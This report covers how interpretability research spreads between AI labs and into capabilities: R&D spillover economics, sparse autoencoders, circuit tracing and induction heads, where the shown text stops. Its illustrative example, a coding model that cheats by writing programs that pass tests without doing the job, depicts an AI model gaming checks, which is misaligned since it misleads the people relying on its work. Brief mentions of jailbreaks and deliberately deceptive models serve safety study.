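# How AI Safety Research Spills Over to Capabilities and to Rival Labs: Interpretability and Biology as Cases

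## What is a research spillover, and why does safety research have two kinds?

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Economists use the idea to explain why companies spend less on research than would be best for society. It also applies to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs compete for customers and staff. They also publish some of their research, so a good idea at one often reaches the others.

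Part of this work is safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes understanding the systems, testing them and aligning them (getting them to do what people want). Most of the rest aims to improve capabilities, meaning what a system can do across tasks. The two are hard to separate because a method that helps engineers understand why a system misbehaves may also help them make it better at its tasks. A safety finding can therefore spill over in two ways. It can help a rival lab, and it can serve a purpose its authors did not intend, such as improving capabilities.

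### Why knowledge leaks

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Using information doesn't leave less of it for others, and passing it on usually costs very little. So once a discovery exists, society does best if everyone can have it for the cost of sending it. But at that price, nobody has a commercial reason to fund the research.

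An inventor who tries to charge more has difficulty because buyers cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. Any buyer can also copy it and undercut the seller. Secrecy works only partly, since using knowledge in a product reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents also protect only partly. In Arrow's example, long tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent might cover uses of that metal, but a second inventor who hears of the result and tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery. A law that made such people pay would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle".

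Arrow concluded that a market economy will underinvest in research, and most of all in basic research, whose results are used only in other research. Much safety research looks like basic research. A paper on how to read an AI system's internal activity is used mainly by other researchers and is not itself a product.

Copying technical knowledge is harder than Arrow assumed when he treated it as nearly free, as *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) pointed out. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This depends mostly on what the firm's people already know, much of which they learn through the firm's own research. Research and development (R&D) therefore both produces new findings and keeps a firm able to understand everyone else's. The second function matters more where findings build on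 earlier findings, where the field moves fast, and where much of the know-how is unwritten. AI research fits that description well, so a published safety method is probably far more useful to a lab that already has a team working on similar methods than to one that would have to hire its first specialist.

Absorptive capacity also affects incentives, because the more that leaks out of rival firms, the more a firm gains from employing researchers who can use it. Cohen and Levinthal added this effect to an older view in which leaks can only discourage research, because competitors use a firm's findings against it. In their model, spillovers can even raise research spending if learning is difficult and a rival's advance does not hurt the firm's own profits too much. AI labs seem to meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful for companies that sell similar products to the same customers.

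### How large spillovers are

Those lost profits also make spillovers hard to measure. A competitor's research brings a firm useful ideas but also takes some of its sales, and a simple comparison of research spending with company performance mixes the two effects. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology, based on whether they patent in the same technical classes, and in the market, based on whether they sell in the same industries. For each firm, the paper added up the R&D of all the others, weighted first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in the market. Research by firms with similar technology should help a firm, while research by firms that use different technology but sell to the same customers should hurt it. To isolate the causal effects, the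 paper used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which shift research spending for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects.

Both effects appeared in the data on US companies, but the gain from knowledge was much larger. The economy as a whole gained at least twice as much from extra R&D as the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. It estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the original study. The published version, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019), concluded that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s.

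The calculation behind the updated figures is short. The median firm's yearly output was 2.345 times its accumulated R&D. A 1% increase in that R&D raised the firm's own output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in R&D at technologically close firms raised it by 0.231%. The social return counts both effects:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

The private return leaves out the gain to others and adds an allowance for sales taken from competitors:

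2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

By these estimates, roughly three quarters of a firm's earnings from extra research come at its competitors' expense, while more than nine tenths of society's gain arises at other firms. The split is approximate because the calculation treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and its allowance for captured sales assumes that half of a rival's loss in market value comes from lost output and half from lower prices.

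Other economists have found smaller gaps between social and private returns. Some technology transfers are paid for by agreement, which makes them sales rather than spillovers, and *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) showed that accounting for them narrows the gap. According to *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics* (Adhami, 2025), this correction reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to 30. Adhami's own estimate is 16 points. It is based on the ages at which firms close rather than on patents, because manufacturing accounts for 64% of patenting but only about 10% of US output. Adhami reasons that stronger spillovers make each generation of new products better, which drives old products, and eventually their makers, out of the market faster. The estimate depends heavily on a theoretical model, but it covers nearly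 the whole private economy.

Publicly funded science may be the closest comparison to safety research that a lab gives away. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States captures only about half of the productivity benefits of its public nondefense R&D. The rest goes abroad, apparently in part through openly accessible scientific work.

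None of these figures describes AI labs, so it would be a mistake to apply any of them, including the 58%, to an interpretability paper. But the distinction between the two effects still applies. Two labs that train language models use similar technology and sell in similar markets, so a finding that one publishes can improve the other's system and also draw customers away from the lab that published it. The estimates also count extra output as a benefit, with no term for the danger that a more capable system might bring.

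### What interpretability researchers look at

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is a very large calculation. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts gradually until the network's outputs come close to what its developers want. They normally stay fixed after training. When somebody types a question, the program turns the text into lists of numbers, and each layer of the network multiplies them by its weights, combines the results and passes them on. Activations are the intermediate numbers this produces for a particular input. In a loosely similar way, the rates on an income tax form are the same for everyone, like weights, while the figures on its intermediate lines depend on who is filling it in, like activations. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and read its activations. Some developers allow this by releasing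 models with open weights, but customers of a closed model usually see only its outputs.

Nobody chooses a neural network's weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what its intermediate numbers mean. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside the network and how this produces its outputs. A single activation seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a place or a tone of voice. One common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activity as a few features at a time. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. This matters for safety because a model might give acceptable answers for reasons its developers would reject, and the answers alone may not reveal those reasons.

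### From safety to capabilities, and from lab to lab

Suppose researchers at one lab find the pattern of activity that appears when a coding model cheats by writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. They could use this pattern to detect cheating, which makes the system safer. They could also use it to remove cheating from training, so that the model learns to write programs that work. That may make the system safer too, but it also makes the model a better programmer. An increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research is called a capabilities externality.

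So far the finding has stayed inside the lab. If the researchers publish it, a competitor can use it for safety, capabilities, or both. Whether a finding is put to a new purpose is separate from whether it reaches another lab, and the table shows each combination for this imaginary discovery.

| Who gains | Safety gain | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab that did the research | It builds a monitor that alerts staff when its coding model cheats | It trains the cheating out, and its model completes more programming tasks |
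| A rival lab | It reads the paper and builds the same monitor for its own model | It uses the method to improve its own coding model and wins customers |

A lab that cared only about profit would want the top row of this table and worry most about the bottom-right cell, while someone who cared only about preventing harm would want the whole left-hand column and care little which lab's monitor it was. Arrow's argument for free distribution looks strongest in the bottom-left cell, because the author loses little when another lab copies the work, and the copy may protect people who use neither lab's products.

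The columns can overlap. A reliable monitor may give a lab the confidence to release a stronger model sooner, and that safety gain would put more capable AI into use without improving the model itself. A single method can also end up in every cell, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer.

### Protein structure prediction as a comparison

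Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a living cell. Biologists can obtain the amino acid sequence fairly easily, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. Protein structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence, and the best-known program for this is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

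The biology research aims to advance biology and medicine and does not in itself make AI systems less likely to cause harm, so it is not safety research. It is a useful comparison because it shows research moving from one lab to another without a safety method also turning into a capability. It also has an agreed measure of success, which interpretability mostly lacks. Scientists can check a predicted shape against one found by experiment. This makes it easier to establish the replication lag, the time between the announcement of a result and a rival's working equivalent.

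The comparison is limited because a program that predicts protein shapes is a specialised tool, and a competitor who copies it does not gain a better general-purpose AI system. The case can show how fast knowledge spreads and who profits from it, but it is much less useful for judging whether sharing safety methods makes AI more dangerous.

### Differential progress and counterfactual contribution

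When a spillover brings both protection and danger, people in AI safety often judge it by differential progress, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied the idea to biotechnology, arguing that society should promote vaccines, sensors and diagnostics and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) used low-emission energy as its model, a case in which advancing one technology reduces the harm from another. In a post introducing the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues called differential progress the broader concept and saw merit in extending their own concept beyond technology.

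The test is relative, so a paper that brings forward safety methods by a year and capabilities by a week would probably pass, even though it makes AI slightly more capable. A paper that speeds up both equally resembles an advance that helps attack and defence alike. Bostrom regarded such an advance as neutral for security, unless it comes from a country "we identify as responsible" and increases that country's lead, which he counted as an advantage. A lab that considers itself the responsible one could reason the same way about its own discoveries. But publishing gives the lead away, so this argument supports doing the research and keeping it private.

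Applying the test requires forecasting what a technology will do and having some power over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that both are sometimes possible. People can also disagree about which technologies are protective and which are dangerous. In that same essay, Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth having early because he thought it would help with other risks, though he acknowledged that it carried dangers of its own.

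Even a correct forecast of a paper's effects can overstate its importance, because someone else might have made the discovery anyway. A paper's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a lab publishes a method in January that a competitor would have found in June, the contribution is about five months of earlier use, plus whatever others built in that time. Arrow mentioned the old observation that inventors often arrive at the same invention simultaneously, as one would expect if they all work from the same earlier knowledge.

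The correction has to apply to both benefits and harms. A lab cannot excuse a capabilities externality because rivals were about to find the method themselves, then take full credit for the same paper's safety gains. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether another group was already close to the result and how long the replication lag was. A short lag is ambiguous, because the competitor may have been nearly there already or may have learned exactly what to do from the paper.

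## How does interpretability research pass from one lab to another?

The sparse autoencoder is a good method to trace between labs because nearly everyone who worked on it published formulas, sizes and dates. Between September 2023 and May 2026, researchers applied it first to small academic models, then to OpenAI's GPT-4, and later to open models from Google and Alibaba. Its reputation declined somewhat over the same period, and that news also spread between labs.

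### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons are a poor unit for studying a network because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few features are present at once. Korean text and academic citations seldom appear together, so they can share neurons without much confusion.

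A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. Call x the list of activations at one layer while the model processes one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix M, adds a list of constants b, and turns negative results into zeros (the ReLU operation):

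c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The new list c is normally longer than x. Each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature, and most entries should be zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which in this version are the rows of M, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

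L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features and multiplies the total by α, a number the researchers choose. Suppose using one more feature at a strength of 0.9 would cut the squared error by 0.81. It would also add 0.9α to the penalty, so it would lower the total loss only if α were below 0.9. A higher α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of each direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

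At OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with top-k, a rule from 2013 that keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then essentially just reconstruction error. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly, and they avoid the penalty's side effect of shrinking the strengths of features that should be active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used Google DeepMind's variant, which has a learned threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero, so the number of active features can differ from one token to the next.

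All of these versions produce numbered features without names. To label them, Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI had published. GPT-4 reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. A label is therefore a hypothesis, sometimes a poor one, and suppressing the feature is a stronger test. When the researchers removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the probability the model gave to a following "s".

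Nothing in this procedure requires the model to handle language, which is why researchers could later use it on models of proteins and DNA.

### From small models to GPT-4

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023. Their affiliations included EleutherAI, Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, but none of the big labs. They worked mainly on two open models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. But they were already using research from the big labs. Their labelling method came from OpenAI, and their account of superposition came from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper.

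Anthropic's own paper followed a few weeks later, on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues credit the outside work as an independent response to the 2022 paper, so the short gap is not evidence of copying. Two groups that started from the same earlier knowledge had reached the same method at almost the same time. Anthropic added scale and detail by splitting the activity of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, using 8 billion samples of activity. Its researchers put the results online for anyone to browse and wrote an appendix of practical advice on training autoencoders, a kind of know-how that papers often leave out.

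OpenAI's paper came eight months later, in June 2024, and described an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. Its baseline was Anthropic's 2023 design, and one of its main improvements addressed a problem Anthropic had reported. In large autoencoders, many features "die", meaning they stop activating during training and never start again. Anthropic had since trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and only 12 million remained active. Gao and colleagues changed how the autoencoder is initialized and added a second loss term that revives dead features. Only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead.

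The autoencoder captured GPT-4's activity imperfectly. When the researchers replaced the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. OpenAI released its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much older open model, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer for the features.

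Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope* on 31 July 2024, almost ten months after Anthropic's paper. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They published the results under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. They argued that few people outside industry could pay for such a collection, and that the best earlier work was on proprietary models, which outsiders could not inspect.

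Lags of eight and ten months probably overstate how long the labs took to catch up. Gao and colleagues already cited 2024 work on autoencoders by Rajamanoharan, one of the DeepMind researchers behind Gemma Scope, so DeepMind had been working on the method for some time before that release. A lag between publications also includes the months a lab spends writing up a version that already works.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

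### Chinese universities and labs

The first large Chinese collection of autoencoders came from a group at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes. In October 2024, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The group trained two sizes at each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. They combined OpenAI's top-k rule with an adjustment that Anthropic had used for the lengths of feature directions, and after training they converted the result into a threshold version like DeepMind's. Because the group already knew the subject, they could do this with published papers and a downloadable model, without private access to an American lab, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity.

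In May 2026, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies the method to the team's own models. It has 14 groups of autoencoders on seven models, with one autoencoder for every layer and 544 in total. In one example, a Qwen model sometimes slipped into Chinese when answering an English question. The team found a Chinese-language feature that was strongly active when this happened, and suppressing it restored the English answer. The team also used features during training to reduce such faults, which moves the method from inspecting models towards improving the product.

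| Published | Work | Models studied | Size | Time after *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Two Pythia models | Layers of 512 and 1,024 activations | Shortly before |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer model | Up to 131,072 features | – |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million features | 8 months |
| July 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Over 30 million features in more than 400 autoencoders | 10 months |
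| October 2024 | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 autoencoders with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each | 12 months |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 | Over 1 trillion parameters trained | 26 months |
| May 2026 | *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 544 autoencoders with about 32,000 to 128,000 features each | 31 months |

Fudan had the method within twelve months, so the 31 months before Qwen-Scope are not how long China took to learn it. Alibaba may also have used autoencoders internally for a while before it published any.

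### Circuit-tracing tools

A list of active features shows what a model is representing, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing tries to recover those steps. It uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, instead of reconstructing the same activity. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which links each feature to the later features it influences and finally to the model's output. In a standard demonstration, researchers ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph shows features for Texas leading to the answer, "Austin". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that such graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

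Anthropic developed the method on its own closed models. On 29 May 2025 it released a software library that produces the graphs for popular open-weight models, with an interactive version on the public website Neuronpedia. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which supports researchers outside the company, led the work with Decode Research. For Gemma 2 they used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already published, so Anthropic's tool relied partly on a competitor's research.

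Other groups quickly took up circuit tracing. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability start-up Goodfire tested the method on a case whose answer was already known. By 6 August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode had published a joint post of replications and extensions (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). In the joint post, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote that understanding AI models is closer to biology than to engineering, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside them.

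In April 2026, Neuronpedia added an extension by OpenMOSS, a Fudan team, running on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Anthropic's version covered the parts of a model that process each token, and OpenMOSS added attention, which moves information between tokens. By October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) had used DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, Fudan's for Llama 3.1, and individual researchers' for Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Its subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which would be a problem for the method because people adopted it when they found neurons hard to interpret.

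### Negative results spread too

Doubts about sparse autoencoders had become public well before that. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, announced that it was giving basic research on them lower priority. The team had wanted a test that would matter to people with no interest in interpretability, and chose the detection of harmful requests. It compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. It tested both methods on new datasets and on jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training.

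The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new material. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new material, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the information about harm. The autoencoders did help the team find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples that a classifier could have learned by mistake, though the team thought simpler methods might have found those as well.

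This was one task on one family of models, and Smith and colleagues said it would not have changed their plans by itself. They also relied on disappointing results from elsewhere. For example, Subhash and Josh's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* found that detectors built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary methods under difficult conditions. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, had supervised that work at MATS. The DeepMind team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders. It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

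A competitor that believed a finding like this could avoid a bill on the scale of Gemma Scope's and try linear probes the same week. Later research did not all move away from autoencoders, though *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the case against them. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. This undermines good reconstruction as a measure of quality, and reconstruction was one of the main things the labs had been improving.

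Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offered a way to reconcile the findings. Autoencoders may well be the wrong tool for detecting a concept researchers already know, but they are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's accidental discovery of formatting differences fits this quite well. The Qwen Team kept working with autoencoders anyway, and one of its applications, classifying toxic text, is close to the task that had gone badly at DeepMind. Nine months after its announcement, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which used a training technique called Matryoshka that Smith and colleagues had identified as promising.

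### The channels compared

Most of these transfers went through publications, but different kinds of publication carry different things, and some channels need none.

| Channel | What it carries | Speed in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Formulas, training advice and reports of failure | Eight months from Anthropic's first autoencoders to OpenAI's much larger one |
| Code and trained autoencoders | Working tools, with the computing cost already paid | Ten weeks from Anthropic's tracing tools to the joint post |
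| Open weights | A model whose activations anyone can read | Immediate for those with enough computing power |
| Outside research programmes | Tools, findings and trained people | Less than five months from Anthropic's 2025 tracing papers to its Fellows' library |
| Start-ups | Independent checks and specialist skill | Goodfire took part in the joint post of August 2025 |
| Staff moves | Experience that nobody has written down | Up to two years for Cunningham |
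| Distillation | A model's behaviour, without the method behind it | As fast as a rival can collect outputs |

Sharing code and trained autoencoders seems to have been the fastest way to pass on a method, and it also reached people who lacked the resources to build the tools from a paper. But outsiders can use these tools only on models with open weights. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a transcoder on Claude, however good the published instructions are, so the shared work concentrated on Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

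Staff moves are harder to trace because author lists do not show who employed whom, or when. They do show the same people bringing their experience to papers from different groups. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the 2023 paper from outside the labs, also co-wrote Anthropic's main 2025 paper on circuit tracing. Callum McDougall co-wrote both that Anthropic paper and DeepMind's negative results.

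Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which requires only access to the product. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). In the same Reuters article, an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

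Chinese labs could not have learned the sparse autoencoder method through distillation, because the method needs a model's activations and a customer sees only outputs. Distillation may copy some of the behaviour that safety training produced, such as refusing certain requests, but it doesn't let the copier look inside the model and check. Alibaba is named on both the US list and Qwen-Scope, so a lab's decision to publish or withhold its interpretability research would affect only part of what such a company can learn from that lab.

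### Interpretability in late 2026

Interpretability's share of AI safety papers has fallen, but the number of interpretability papers has grown. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Work on interpreting and understanding models made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020, or about 19 of only 34, and 32.5% in 2025, or about 417 of 1,282. Far more people can therefore now use what a lab releases. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the labs' own work appears.

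Every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026. The teams' methods have become more varied since 2023. An OpenAI project on Neuronpedia makes most of a model's weights zero so that its circuits are easier to follow. Anthropic tried something related before it settled on autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues forced models to use very few neurons at a time, but found that single neurons still mixed several meanings. At Anthropic, demand for new methods now comes partly from the people who check finished models for hidden problems. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment, wrote in September that such audits were "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, and he gave interpretability as an example.

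## Has interpretability research made AI models more capable?

The best-documented case of safety research influencing model design began with a March 2022 Anthropic study of how language models repeat patterns. Within a year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had drawn on it twice to design alternatives to the standard language model. In some later cases, the research had little to do with safety, and in others the improvement was narrow.

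### How induction heads copy

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, networks that use attention to let each token draw on information from any earlier token. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads, each of which copies information from certain earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

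When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to locate "sat" and makes it more likely as the next word. The same two steps then make "on" more likely, and so on to the end of the sentence. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head makes B more likely when A appears again.

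The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability.

Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's error on the 500th token with its error on the 50th. Across 34 models, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models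 removed much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

A later experiment in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the hypothesis for somewhat bigger models, though only on one artificial prediction task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance when their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

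Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for the work. They hoped that understanding a model's internal mechanisms would help people anticipate problems in more powerful models, and they worried that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly during training. But they had also identified a small mechanism that seemed to explain much of what made Transformers useful, so anyone trying to replace the Transformer could now check a new design for it.

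### H3 and Hyena

People wanted to replace attention because it takes a lot of computation on long texts. It compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling a text's length takes about four times as much computation. A state space model reads the text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only roughly doubles the computation. In 2022, such models were still clearly worse than Transformers at language.

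Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two toy tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction head task, a special symbol appears in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs, such as "a 2" and "c 4", and must then give the number paired with one of the letters. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did much worse than attention on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens that were far apart.

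They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One component tracks the most recent tokens, and another can hold information for the rest of the text. Multiplications between them act as gates. If "a" is followed by 3, one gate lets the 3 into long-term storage, and when "a" appears again, another gate lets the 3 out.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
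| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models in the last column had about 125 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text.

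H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between GSS and the Transformer, a large gain from work on two toy tasks. But the version that beat the Transformer was a hybrid with two ordinary attention layers. It was only 0.2 points better than GSS with two attention layers, where attention could presumably do the copying itself. The toy tasks also didn't fully predict results on real text, where S4D did worse than GSS despite doing better on both tasks.

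Fu and colleagues built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. On the Pile, a large collection of text, the biggest had a perplexity of 5.4 (lower is better), compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open Transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer. This speed came from the basic properties of state space models and had little to do with interpretability. A separate method for running these models efficiently on graphics chips also made training faster.

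*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the approach further, and some of the same people worked on it. They made the toy tasks harder, with more symbols and much longer sequences, and chose their design partly by how well it performed on them. Hyena generalises H3, replacing the state space components with long filters that a small network generates. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The ranking of designs on these harder tasks also matched their ranking on the Pile, which surprised Poli and colleagues. If that held more widely, a developer could reject a bad design after a short test instead of a long training run.

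On ordinary text the gains were modest. Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity of 18.6 (lower is better) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On the Pile, with 355 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 9.2 to the Transformer's 9.1 and used about 18% less computation. Smaller Hyena models, with around 125 to 150 million parameters, saved almost no computation. Hyena was 100 times as fast as an optimised form of attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens, but no faster on those shorter than about 4,000.

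Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the Transformer, but their descendants have done better than many people expected. Tri Dao, a joint first author of the H3 paper, and Albert Gu released Mamba in December 2023. Mamba's basic block builds on H3's, and one of its tests was an induction head task. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Evo 2, a model of DNA, is based on a descendant of Hyena.

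The interpretability work by Olsson and colleagues probably sped up this research, though more likely by months than years. It gave researchers a reason to think that copying was the missing ability, and an idea of how a network could do it. But the weakness would have shown up as soon as somebody tried state space models on a task that involved recalling text, and several groups were already trying to improve these models. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they loosely based H3's structure on linear attention, an older attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, points out that Poli and colleagues acknowledged their work "would not have been possible" without research on how Transformers work internally. But scientists tend to be generous in acknowledgements, so this is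 weak evidence about what they would otherwise have done.

### Attention sinks

Research on attention also led to an improvement that production models now use. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head must still put that weight somewhere. Language models commonly learn to put it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

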